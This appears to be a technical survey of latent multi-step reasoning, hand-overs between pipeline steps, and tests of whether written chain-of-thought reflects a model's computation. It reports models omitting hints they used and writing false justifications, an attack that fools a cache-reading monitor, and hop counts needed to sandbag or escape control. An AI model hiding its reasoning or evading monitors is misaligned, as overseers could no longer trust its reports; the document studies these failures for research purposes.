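Frequent failure on two-hop questions about well-known facts was a limit of particular models, not of all language models. On the same two-hop questions from Greenblatt, GPT-4 got 9.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly better at latent reasoning and concluded that adding parameters would not do much to improve it. Something in the development of later models did improve it, but the companies have not said what. In 2026, Detkov and colleagues found that large open models still often fail at two hops from memory.

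Astra can still manage only a limited number of unwritten steps, although the limit is higher than before. Any model must have such a limit if it has a fixed number of layers and cannot send results back to the early ones without writing them out. If the hypothesis about Astra's cache were true, the limit could rise with the length of the text.

Large models also fail to use results they have found. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, far more than the models in most of the patching experiments, yet it sometimes retrieved both numbers without adding them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check Astra for this failure, because that requires access to its hidden states.

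It is unknown whether the two-hop curse persists, because the questions for Gemini 3 Pro and Astra used facts from the models' original training, while the curse concerns facts added by fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if models struggled with even two unwritten hops, they would probably also have to write out the complex reasoning needed to cause serious harm. Astra no longer struggles with two hops between familiar facts, so this argument is now much less reassuring. Subramani guesses that a model would need at most about three hops to deliberately underperform on a test in a simple way, but many more to escape human control.

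## Passing intermediate results between the steps of a pipeline

Developers can get around the limit on unwritten steps by giving a model one step at a time. In a *decomposed pipeline*, separate model calls or agents each solve one step and pass their output to the next. For the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", the first call answers "Who performed Imagine?" and the second answers "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" Neither call needs a latent intermediate answer, but the pipeline still fails if the second call doesn't receive something it needs or doesn't use what it receives.

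A hand-over can take three forms. In the table, "the same model" includes several agents that run identical copies of one model.

| | Text | Hidden vectors or cached state, same model | Vectors sent to a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves | What the sender writes down | With a full cache, everything the sender's own next step could have read | What a trained translation keeps |
| Loses | Alternatives, doubts and context that the sender leaves out | Nothing with a full cache, more with a single vector or a few layers | Whatever the translation misses |
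| What a person can inspect | The whole message | Nothing without a decoding tool | Nothing without a decoding tool |
| Works with | Any model | Copies of the same model | Pairs of models with a trained translation |

### Text hand-overs

Passing a result as text solves the problems of lateness and form, because a written name enters the receiving model at its first layer as an ordinary word. But passing only the result can remove information that a later step needs. Suppose the question is who the performer of "Imagine" was married to when he recorded it. If the second call receives only "Who was John Lennon married to?", it can truthfully answer "Cynthia Powell", his first wife. The first call found the right bridge entity, but the hand-over omitted the condition about when the song was recorded, along with any indication of confidence in that answer. A model that writes a single chain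 of thought still has the original question in its context and can refer back to that condition.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of separate calls. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote sub-questions and answers in a single context. In the other, called *factored decomposition*, it answered each sub-question in a fresh context containing only that sub-question, with any earlier answers it needed filled in. They tested a model from the generation of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

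| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changes after researchers add mistakes to the steps | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a misleading bias, such as a suggested answer | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The separate contexts seem to have protected the model from bias, because sub-questions in a single context did worse than an ordinary chain of thought. The second row shows that the sub-question format alone made the final answer depend much more on the written steps. This makes the steps more informative to a reader, but also makes a mistake in one step more likely to spoil the answer.

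More recent evidence suggests that correct intermediate answers help more than a good list of sub-questions. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Final Exam*, collected 449 university homework and exam problems and divided the instructors' solutions into steps, each with a sub-question and an answer. They then studied the problems that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, had failed to solve. Before asking for the final answer, they gave the model one of four kinds of help:

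- every sub-question up to a certain step, with the answers
- the same sub-questions without the answers
- one sub-question with its answer
- one sub-question without its answer

A single sub-question with its correct answer helped nearly as much as a long series of sub-questions without answers. Answers helped most in the middle of a solution, where a step often combines several earlier results. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is producing correct intermediate results and keeping them correct, and that it is better at using them once they are available.

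The long series contained no answers, so the finding doesn't mean that one answer can replace a worked solution. An answer from late in a solution may also reveal most of the remaining work. Instructors supplied the answers, but a real pipeline has to produce its own.

### Hidden vectors within one model

A latent chain-of-thought model passes its intermediate results between steps as vectors, called *latent tokens*, which it feeds back in as input. Two common designs, Coconut and CODI, learn from written solutions. Coconut replaces the written steps one at a time with latent tokens during training. CODI trains the same model to solve problems both in writing and with latent tokens, and makes the hidden states just before the answer similar in the two cases.

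Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether CODI forms each intermediate result in turn. They trained a three-layer model with six latent tokens on chains of arithmetic:

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

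With two or three hops, the model formed every intermediate result. With four or more, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two, even when the chain had 31 hops. When they replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply, and on long chains they could no longer decode even the last intermediate result.

The proposed explanation is that a model can skip early steps when they hardly affect the answer. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so many different earlier results lead to the same remainder. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and erase some information like this. A prime divisor shares no factor with any smaller multiplier, so every earlier result still affects the answer and the model would have to track the whole chain. Giving the model up to 20 latent tokens did not make it form more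 of the intermediate results on 31-hop chains.

The two-hop version also shows that a latent token can contain a decodable result without being able to support the answer on its own. The researchers could decode the intermediate result from all six latent tokens. But when they blocked the answer's access to all but one latent position, each of the first four tokens restored most of the accuracy, while neither of the last two did.

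Models may not need the latent tokens for some tasks. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, and made them answer before they had used all six latent tokens. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with six. Models that wrote their reasoning in words needed 47% to 98% of it to settle on their answers.

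Coconut's apparent benefit from latent reasoning on these puzzles came from the worked solutions in its training. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained one model to answer both with and without latent tokens, the advantage of using them almost disappeared.

On grade-school arithmetic, the models did need some of their latent tokens. The researchers applied the logit lens to these tokens and searched for the steps of a known correct solution. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the questions a model answered correctly, depending on the model, but for only 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared at most 8% of the time, so chance alone does not explain the matches. However, the search could take the numbers to be added or multiplied from the question. When it could not, the success rate in three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because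 their latent tokens mostly contained the results of steps and not the working.

They also developed a way to decode a solution without an answer key. The method proposes a calculation that a latent token might represent, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes as predicted. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, it found a full solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. These models learned from written solutions, so their latent tokens may be unusually easy to read. A model that learned latent reasoning during its original training might not have steps that correspond to words or numbers.

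### Passing a cache to another agent

Agents that run the same model can exchange much more than one vector per step. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn. The first three each generate up to 80 latent tokens instead of text, and the solver writes the answer. After each of the first three agents finishes, the system places a copy of its key-value cache in front of the next agent's, layer by layer.

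Before LatentMAS feeds a hidden state h back in, it converts the state from the form the model uses for output to the form it uses for input:

e = h × Wₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ × W_in

W_in holds the input vectors for all the model's tokens, and W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the model's output matrix. The conversion needs no training and addresses the same mismatch between output and input that Balesni and colleagues blamed for the two-hop curse.

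Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than the alternatives, 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than agents that exchange text, and about four times the speed. They describe the transfer as lossless, and a full cache contains everything the sender's own next step could have read. But the receiver's early layers can't use a result that the sender formed in a late layer unless a later latent token has carried it back to the first layer.

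#### Does the receiver use the message?

Higher accuracy does not show that the receiver used what the sender worked out. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver a cache that the sender had produced for a different question. In one task, only the sender saw four made-up facts, and the receiver had to answer a question about them. In the others, the receiver saw an ordinary benchmark question that it could solve alone. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

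| Cache that the receiver gets | Private facts | GSM8K (math) | ARC-Challenge (science) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the right question | 100% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| From a different question | 11% | 93.7% | 97.0% | 74.8% |

The cache can transmit facts. With the wrong cache, the receiver scored below the 25% expected from guessing, because about 64% of its answers followed the facts in that cache. On the benchmarks, however, it made no detectable difference whether the cache came from the right question.

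On MedQA, the receiver did almost as well with a cache from an unrelated question as with the right one, so it needed only a normal-looking cache. Filling the cache with zeros cut accuracy by 14.7 points, so that comparison alone could have misleadingly suggested that the message was useful.

The message may help more on harder questions. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that a LatentMAS message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 15 points. A message from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on the message coming from the same problem. The test had only 60 problems, and the 95% interval for the 6.7 points runs from 0.4 to 12.5.

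For short facts, plain text worked about as well as the cache or better. When Cheng and colleagues copied the private facts into the receiver's prompt, Qwen3-8B again scored 100%. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored almost 100% with text but only about 85% with the cache. This does not fully compare the two methods, since the sender did not have to select what to write. Sending only some layers of the cache lost most of the benefit. With KVComm, which sent the cache from 11 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers in this test, the receiver scored 32% with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one.

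#### Reading the message from outside

People can't read a cache directly, but a trained tool can recover part of its content. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, built a small reader that compares a vector message with a list of possible answers. From the latent tokens of a CODI model, it picked the model's eventual answer out of four candidates 76% of the time. It could also check whether the facts in a cache agreed with the sender's public statements. In artificial tests, it caught 93% of swapped messages and falsely flagged about 5% of honest ones.

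The reader was much less reliable against deliberate attacks. An attacker who knew how the reader worked could change each layer of the cache by at most 1% of its size and, in about 70% of cases, pass the check and make the receiver give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. One reason is that the reader compresses the cache before checking it, so it misses some changes that affect the receiver.

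### Vectors sent between different models

Two models usually represent the same concept by different vectors, so one can't directly use the other's cache. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) trains a network to translate one model's cache for another to use. Cheng and colleagues tested whether its released version could pass the private facts from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 23% whether the cache came from the right question or a different one, so they found no sign that the facts had been transferred. It scored over 99% when the facts were in its prompt as text.

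This failure was found with one trained translation and one kind of fact, and other translations may do better. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained a different translation to reconstruct the cache that the receiver would have produced itself. When the receiver had not seen the source material, this method beat both text and C2C in 33 of 36 combinations of task and Qwen3 model pair. The private-facts test would be a good way to check whether such gains come from information about the particular question.

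### Astra with notes and with saved reasoning

How results are passed between steps also seems to matter for frontier models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways to run Astra on turn-based games without instructions. Each game takes many separate requests, so Astra has to carry what it has learned from one request to the next. In the standard setup, it carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. In the other, OpenAI's interface also preserves Astra's reasoning state between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't see.

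Astra's best score was 62.7% with notes and 99.9% with the saved state. The table shows how the scores varied with the reasoning effort that the testers selected:

| Reasoning effort | Notes | Saved reasoning state |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

It is tempting to conclude that Astra's notes left out over a third of what it needed. But the two setups differ in several other ways:

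- The best scores come from different levels of effort, although the gap is still 36 points when both use the maximum.
- The second setup also uses *compaction*, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Astra may therefore have kept more of the game's history as well as its reasoning.
- The second setup used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both solved, so the amount of computation was not the same.

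The bottom row suggests that the saved reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little reasoning to save, yet the second setup still scored 61 points higher. The longer conversation may account for much of that difference. ARC Prize also doesn't specify whether the saved state is vectors or ordinary text that OpenAI hides from users, so the comparison isn't evidence that vectors carry results better than text. A clearer test would give Astra the same history, compaction and reasoning effort in both setups and remove the saved reasoning from only one.

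### How losses add up

Even small losses at each hand-over become serious in a long pipeline. If each of five steps gives the right result 98% of the time, all five are right in

0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of cases.

Now suppose that the next step also takes up each correct result only 95% of the time. The last result has to make it into the final answer, so there are five chances to lose one:

(0.98 × 0.95)⁵ ≈ 70%.

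A developer who tested each step separately would measure 98% accuracy and miss the larger problem, which is uptake. Making every step perfect would raise overall accuracy only to 77%, while raising uptake from 95% to 99% would raise it to 86%.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that any one of them makes the final answer wrong. Failures probably cluster on hard questions, which would raise the success rate above 70%. The pipeline would succeed 93% of the time if all the failures fell on the same questions, and about 66% of the time if no two fell on the same question. A later step might also correct an earlier mistake.

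The same arithmetic casts some doubt on one of Gao and colleagues' conclusions. They infer that single steps are not the main bottleneck because Gemini 3 Flash got about 80% to 90% of them right when given the correct earlier steps. But the text-only problems the model failed had about 11 steps on average. If each step succeeds 85% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 succeed only 17% of the time. Ordinary mistakes in single steps could therefore explain many of the failures, even if the model has no special difficulty carrying results forward.

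### Design rules for hand-overs

- Write short results such as names, dates and numbers as text, and use the name itself in the next question. "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" is safer than "Who is the performer's spouse?"
- Pass on the conditions that later steps need, such as a date, along with the result. Hide the original question from a step only if protection from a misleading prompt is worth some loss of accuracy.
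- Spend more effort on checking intermediate answers than on refining the list of sub-questions, especially in the middle of a long solution.
- Use vectors or cached state where the receiver lacks information that would be hard to write down. Before relying on them, swap in a message from a different question and confirm that accuracy falls.
- If people have to check a vector hand-over, make the sender state its result in text too, but do not assume that the text and the vectors agree.
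- Measure how often each step is right and how often the next step uses its result as two separate numbers.

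## Tests of whether a stated intermediate result can be relied on

A pipeline that passes results as text works only if the written results are right and the next step uses them. Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pens, sells 9 pens and divides the rest equally among three classrooms. Asked how many pens each classroom gets, a model writes 36, then 27, and then its answer, 9. Whether a developer can rely on the 27 depends on three things:

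- *Correctness*: is 27 the right number of remaining pens?
- *Match*: is 27 also the number that the model computed internally?
- *Dependence*: would the answer have been different if the model had written another number?

Any one of these can hold without the other two, as in these invented cases:

| What happens inside the model | What it writes | Correct? | Match? | Dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
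| It miscalculates the remainder as 30 and divides that | 36, 27, 10 | Yes | No | No |
| It miscalculates the remainder as 30 but remembers the answer from its training data | 36, 30, 9 | No | Yes | No |
| It finds 27, writes 30 by mistake and divides the written number | 36, 30, 10 | No | No | Yes |

The text "36, 27, 9" is ambiguous because a model that remembered the answer and filled in plausible steps could write the same thing.

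### Recomputing the result

The simplest test is to get the result another way. A line of code can check 36 − 9, and a developer can look up a fact or ask a different model. A second run of the same model is a weaker check because it may repeat the mistake.

Recomputing a result tests only whether it is correct, and the recomputation has to start from the original problem. If the model wrongly writes 34 for the three boxes and then 25 for the remainder, the subtraction is correct, but 25 is still wrong. A wrong number may do no harm if the model later notices and corrects it.

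Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used a more expensive method to find the step that ruins a solution. They collected incorrect solutions to hard mathematics problems from two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. From many points in each solution, they let the model finish again several times and measured

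recovery rate = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations

The failing step is the first one after which the recovery rate stays at or below 10% for the rest of the solution. If 7 of 8 continuations from "36" reach the correct answer, 9, but none from "36, 30" or any later point do, then 30 is the failing step. This method needs problems with known answers, so it suits development better than live use.

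### Changing the stated value

A model might write 27 as an intermediate result that must be divided by 3, and then answer 9. To test whether the answer depends on the written 27, a developer can change it to 30, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the model continue. If the model answers 10, it followed the edited text, because 30 ÷ 3 = 10. If it answers 9, it ignored the edit. Any other answer means the edit disrupted the model's calculation without determining the result.

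The new value should be chosen carefully. Changing 27 to 28 would imply an answer of 9⅓, which the model might round to 9, the original answer. The edit would then appear to have had no effect even though the model used it.

One trial proves little, so the test should cover many different problems that the model normally gets right. Suppose that in 200 trials the model follows the edit 150 times, ignores it 30 times and gives some other answer 20 times. The follow rate is 75%, with a 95% margin of

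1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 6 percentage points.

A control run leaves the original value in place and lets the model continue from the same point. If the model gives the target answer in 75% of edited runs and 2% of control runs, the edit accounts for about 73 percentage points.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, use a stricter score that also looks at the unedited run. Let C(m) be the answer that a written result m implies, so that C(27) = 9 and C(30) = 10. Then

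consistency = share of problems where the original answer equals C(original result)

strong faithfulness = share of problems where this holds *and* the new answer equals C(edited result)

If the original answer fits the written result in 190 of 200 problems, and the model also follows the edit in 144 of those, consistency is 95% and strong faithfulness is 72%. The 23-point gap is the share of problems where the written steps looked reliable but the model did not follow the edit.

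#### Why neither outcome is conclusive

A model whose answer follows an edited step may still have reached its original answer by a parallel internal route. In the unedited run, it may have produced the answer 9 from memory while also writing steps that lead to 9. The edit makes the two routes disagree, and the model's answer may then follow the text. The test therefore shows that the written number *can* determine the answer, but not that it did so in the unedited run. Parallel routes are a realistic possibility for short problems, since current models can do several steps without writing them down.

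A model that ignores an edit may be correcting an error. The question still contains the three boxes and the 9 pens sold, so the model may work out that 30 is wrong. If it writes "Wait, 36 − 9 is 27", the developer should count that response separately. But the model may also make the correction without writing it out.

When a model ignores an edit to an intermediate result, two further tests help explain why. One is to give the last step only "30 pens remain" and the instruction to divide them among three classrooms. If the model answers 10, it can use the written number, and something in the full question interfered with its use. The other is to change a value the model cannot recompute, such as a stock count from a database, everywhere it appears, so that the model has no basis for correcting the new value.

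### Edits in arithmetic, grading and code

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) reports that the intermediate numbers a model writes can work much like variables in a program. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplication and to find the path with the highest total through a number grid. They then replaced one intermediate number at random and calculated what the remaining steps should give. In 8493 × 7, changing a carry from 2 to 4 changed the model's result from 59451 to 59471, as predicted.

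The edits succeeded less often in multiplication than in the grid task. They most often failed because the model took a shortcut, usually when multiplying by 0 or 1. When multiplying 7967 by 1000, for example, it copied the digits of 7967 and ignored an edited carry. Even a model trained to follow a fixed procedure can therefore use written values in some lines and ignore them in others.

Somov and colleagues tested 12 general models on tasks where the written steps determine the answer. In one, the model fills in a true-or-false rubric for a chemistry answer and adds up the grade. In another, it tracks the variables of a short Python function line by line and predicts the output. The table gives the gap between consistency and strong faithfulness for the Qwen3 models, in percentage points:

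| Qwen3 model | Grading with a rubric | Tracing code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 27 | 13 |
| 4 billion | 24 | 32 |
| 8 billion | 11 | 25 |
| 14 billion | 15 | 32 |
| 32 billion | 10 | 42 |
| 235 billion | 13 | 58 |

Larger models generally followed the rubric more reliably than smaller ones, but were less reliable at following the code trace. This is probably because a strong model can predict a short function's output directly from the code, but needs the rubric items to calculate a grade. In the code task, the largest model's output matched its own trace 74% of the time, but its strong faithfulness was 16%.

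Some of that 58-point gap may be error correction, because an edited trace contradicts a program that the model can still see. Somov and colleagues corrected steps that the model had got wrong and introduced errors into steps that it had got right. A model that ignores edits only to avoid errors should follow the corrections more often than the introduced errors. Most models did the opposite, which suggests that error correction doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrections came from problems where the model had already made a mistake, and those problems may be harder in general.

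The problem largely disappeared when the model passed the written steps to an external tool that calculated the final answer, and this is the most useful finding for pipelines. Stronger instructions to use the edited steps helped only a little. A model may also fail to follow an edit because it can't do the final calculation, and a tool removes that difficulty.

### Cutting or replacing the written steps

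*Faithfulness* is how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several tests of faithfulness that researchers still use. They tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one test, researchers cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of grade-school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Answers can depend on the reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 42% to 43%, yet only the algebra answers depended on the reasoning more.

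In another test, a second model inserted a mistake and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%, but the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, which gives 6%. This was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen the closest option, its answer would have stayed at 7.2%, and it would have appeared to ignore the text. An edit test should therefore use open answers or include the implied answer among the options.

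Lanham and colleagues also found that replacing the reasoning with dots removed its benefit, while rewording it made little difference. These results suggest that this model benefited from the content of the text rather than from extra computation or a code hidden in the wording. Some newer models can do useful computation while processing the dots, so a correct answer after this replacement would not show that they had ignored the original text.

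Cutting the text shows what the model can do without the missing steps, but not whether it used them when they were there. A model that answers 9 after reading only "36" can do the last two steps internally, but it might still have relied on a written 27. Cutting can therefore understate how much the model depends on the written steps, while editing them can overstate it.

### Comparing the text with a probe

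Researchers test whether a written result matches the internal one by comparing the text with a probe's reading. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) did this for small arithmetic problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. The study was first titled *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think*, which refers to whether a model works out the answer before it writes or while writing.

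The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer and token position. The test problems contained no equation from the training problems. These are the best accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Value | Before the written steps | During the written steps |
|---|---|---|
| B, the intermediate result | 50.5% | 100% |
| A, the final answer | 17.9% | 100% |

The same pattern appeared in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, so the models seem to have computed the answer while writing. But a linear probe can miss a value that a model represents in another form. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do more before they write anything.

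Kudo and colleagues also looked at problems where Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value for B. The probe had often found the correct value at an earlier point, so the model had apparently worked it out and then written a different one, like the model that finds 27 and writes 30. The researchers don't know why this happens.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the text with an internal readout at every step, in nine models and on seven question sets. They used the logit lens to check whether the model gave the correct final answer a probability above 0.3, and also checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 92% for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on knowledge questions to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on planning problems.

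Of about 168,000 mismatches the researchers detected, 58.0% came at steps where the readout barely changed. They interpret these steps as text the model wrote after it had settled on an answer. When they replaced the text at some of these steps, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. This supports their interpretation, though the steps could still serve as a check that rarely changes the outcome.

The 61.9% is harder to interpret. The logit lens estimates the next word, and after a sentence that already gives the answer, the next word is probably something else. The lens may then give the answer a low probability even though the model has already computed it, and the step counts as a mismatch. On a true-or-false question, a probability above 0.3 also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has settled on an answer. Li and colleagues got similar averages with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and checked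 the readout with other tools, but these checks don't show which mismatches occur because the model settled on its answer early. The study also tracks only the final answer, so it doesn't test whether a stated intermediate result, such as 27, matches the one inside the model.

#### Probes that detect an error but not its location

Tests on Qwen3 solutions give little support for using a probe to flag the faulty step. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the hidden states whether a solution would end in the right answer. It ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 77–78% for a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking.

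At the end of the 8-billion-parameter model's incorrect solutions, the probe still predicted success for 81% of those ruined by a single step and 47% of those the model could still have rescued. Because most solutions were correct, a 50% cutoff favors predicting success. A stricter cutoff would miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms.

No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that used only the length of the solution and guessed a step near the end. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. These results give developers no reason to trust a probe to find the failing step without comparing it with simple rules. The task may be partly impossible for any probe that runs while the model is writing, because whether a solution is still recoverable depends partly on what the model writes next.

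### Changing the internal value

Activation patching can change the number a model holds internally without changing the visible text. In the pens example, the text would still read 27, but the hidden states at that position would come from a run where the model wrote 30. An answer of 10 would show that the model used the internal value.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this test directly with text edits. Their prompts list facts about made-up names and ask the model to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing the name it reaches at each step. For every step, they prepared a second prompt with one fact changed so that the step leads to a different name, and they knew in advance what final answer that name should produce. They then tried both interventions on the same steps, editing the written name or replacing only the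 hidden states behind it.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit gives the predicted answer | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Internal patch gives the predicted answer | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Internal patch, chains of two facts | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Internal patch, chains of six facts | 75–79% | 29.7% |

In Qwen3-4B, the same patch at a random position gave the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, so the position of the written name matters. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate dependence, especially on short chains. In that model, the difference was 20.2 points for chains of two facts and 6.6 points for chains of six.

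The difference may also arise at least partly because the patch leaves the original name in the text, where later positions can still read it in the layers below the patch. When the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model certainly needed, the model gave the predicted answer in only 83% of cases. The patch therefore fails fairly often even when the model uses the information. The true dependence may lie between the two figures, both of which are high for Qwen3-4B on this artificial task.

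Patching very early layers is almost the same as changing the word, so it shows little that a text edit wouldn't. Patching late layers had no effect here, because the model had already read the relevant information. A developer who patches only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a written result doesn't matter.

### Causes that the text leaves out

A written result can pass an edit test even if the model produced it to fit an answer it already had. Suppose the pens question comes with a note that the answer is 10. The model might write 36, 30, 10 without mentioning the note. If a developer changes the 30 to 33, the model may well answer 11, because its answer depends on the written number even though the original 30 came from the note.

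In 2025, Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, mention the hints they use. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

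In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. Claude learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. Anthropic notes that the questions were artificial and not hard enough to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, it may be more difficult for a model to leave out the information it relies on.

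Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. They repeated the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the relevant answers did not mention the hint. But when they replaced the reasoning in those cases with dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even when the text never mentions it.

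Their evidence that more attempts reveal the hint is less reassuring. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. If attempts are independent and each has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%.

A user who reads one answer would therefore still miss the hint most of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was metadata or a marked option.

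METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests thinking of written reasoning as a scratchpad for memory and planning, rather than as a complete account of the model's thinking. That standard is sensible for most pipelines. A developer who needs the right number of pens can accept reasoning that leaves things out, as long as the 27 is correct and the next step uses it. The standard is too weak for someone who needs to know why the model reached a decision.

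#### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Recent progress has not made written reasoning uniformly more informative. OpenAI tested how well a second model could infer what Astra had done from its chain of thought, its actions and final outputs, or both. In some tests, the second model had to judge whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, it had to identify a method that Astra must have used. The score combines the share of real cases that the second model detects with the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears:

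score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Detecting 90% of real cases and clearing 80% of innocent ones gives 72%. A second model that always raised the alarm would score zero.

When the second model saw only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra writing less. Astra's reasoning is more often empty or nearly empty, and it often lacks the evidence the second model needs. The difference mostly disappears when Astra's reasoning is longer, but not in every test. On some health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

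The results were better when the second model saw only Astra's actions and final outputs. It scored higher on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers to the health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often. OpenAI ran these tests without asking Astra to hide anything. The tests don't measure whether a stated number is correct, but they suggest that a model that needs to write less may leave fewer intermediate results to check in a pipeline, so a developer who wants to check a result should ask for it explicitly.

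### A needed digit that disappears

All of these tests assume that a result does not change once it is written. This is not always true of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. It is a *text diffusion model*, which starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, so it can change an early word after writing a later one.

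The researchers asked the model to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. To calculate the next number, the model needs the 3 that it is supposed to hide. In some runs, it first wrote the 3, filled in the later numbers, and then changed the 3 to "Gold". The final text was correct but no longer contained the intermediate result.

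A better test would be to change the 3 in an unfinished version and check whether the later numbers change, because editing the final text would miss this step. Engels and colleagues describe the digit as necessary for the later numbers, but they infer this from the order in which the tokens appeared and did not test it by changing the digit. The model also sometimes failed to make the replacement.

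DiffusionGemma can also make an answer look as if it came before the reasoning. When the researchers asked it to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and put the answer first, the model initially wrote 9, then changed it to 8 after filling in the explanation below. In an ordinary left-to-right model, an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, but here it apparently did.

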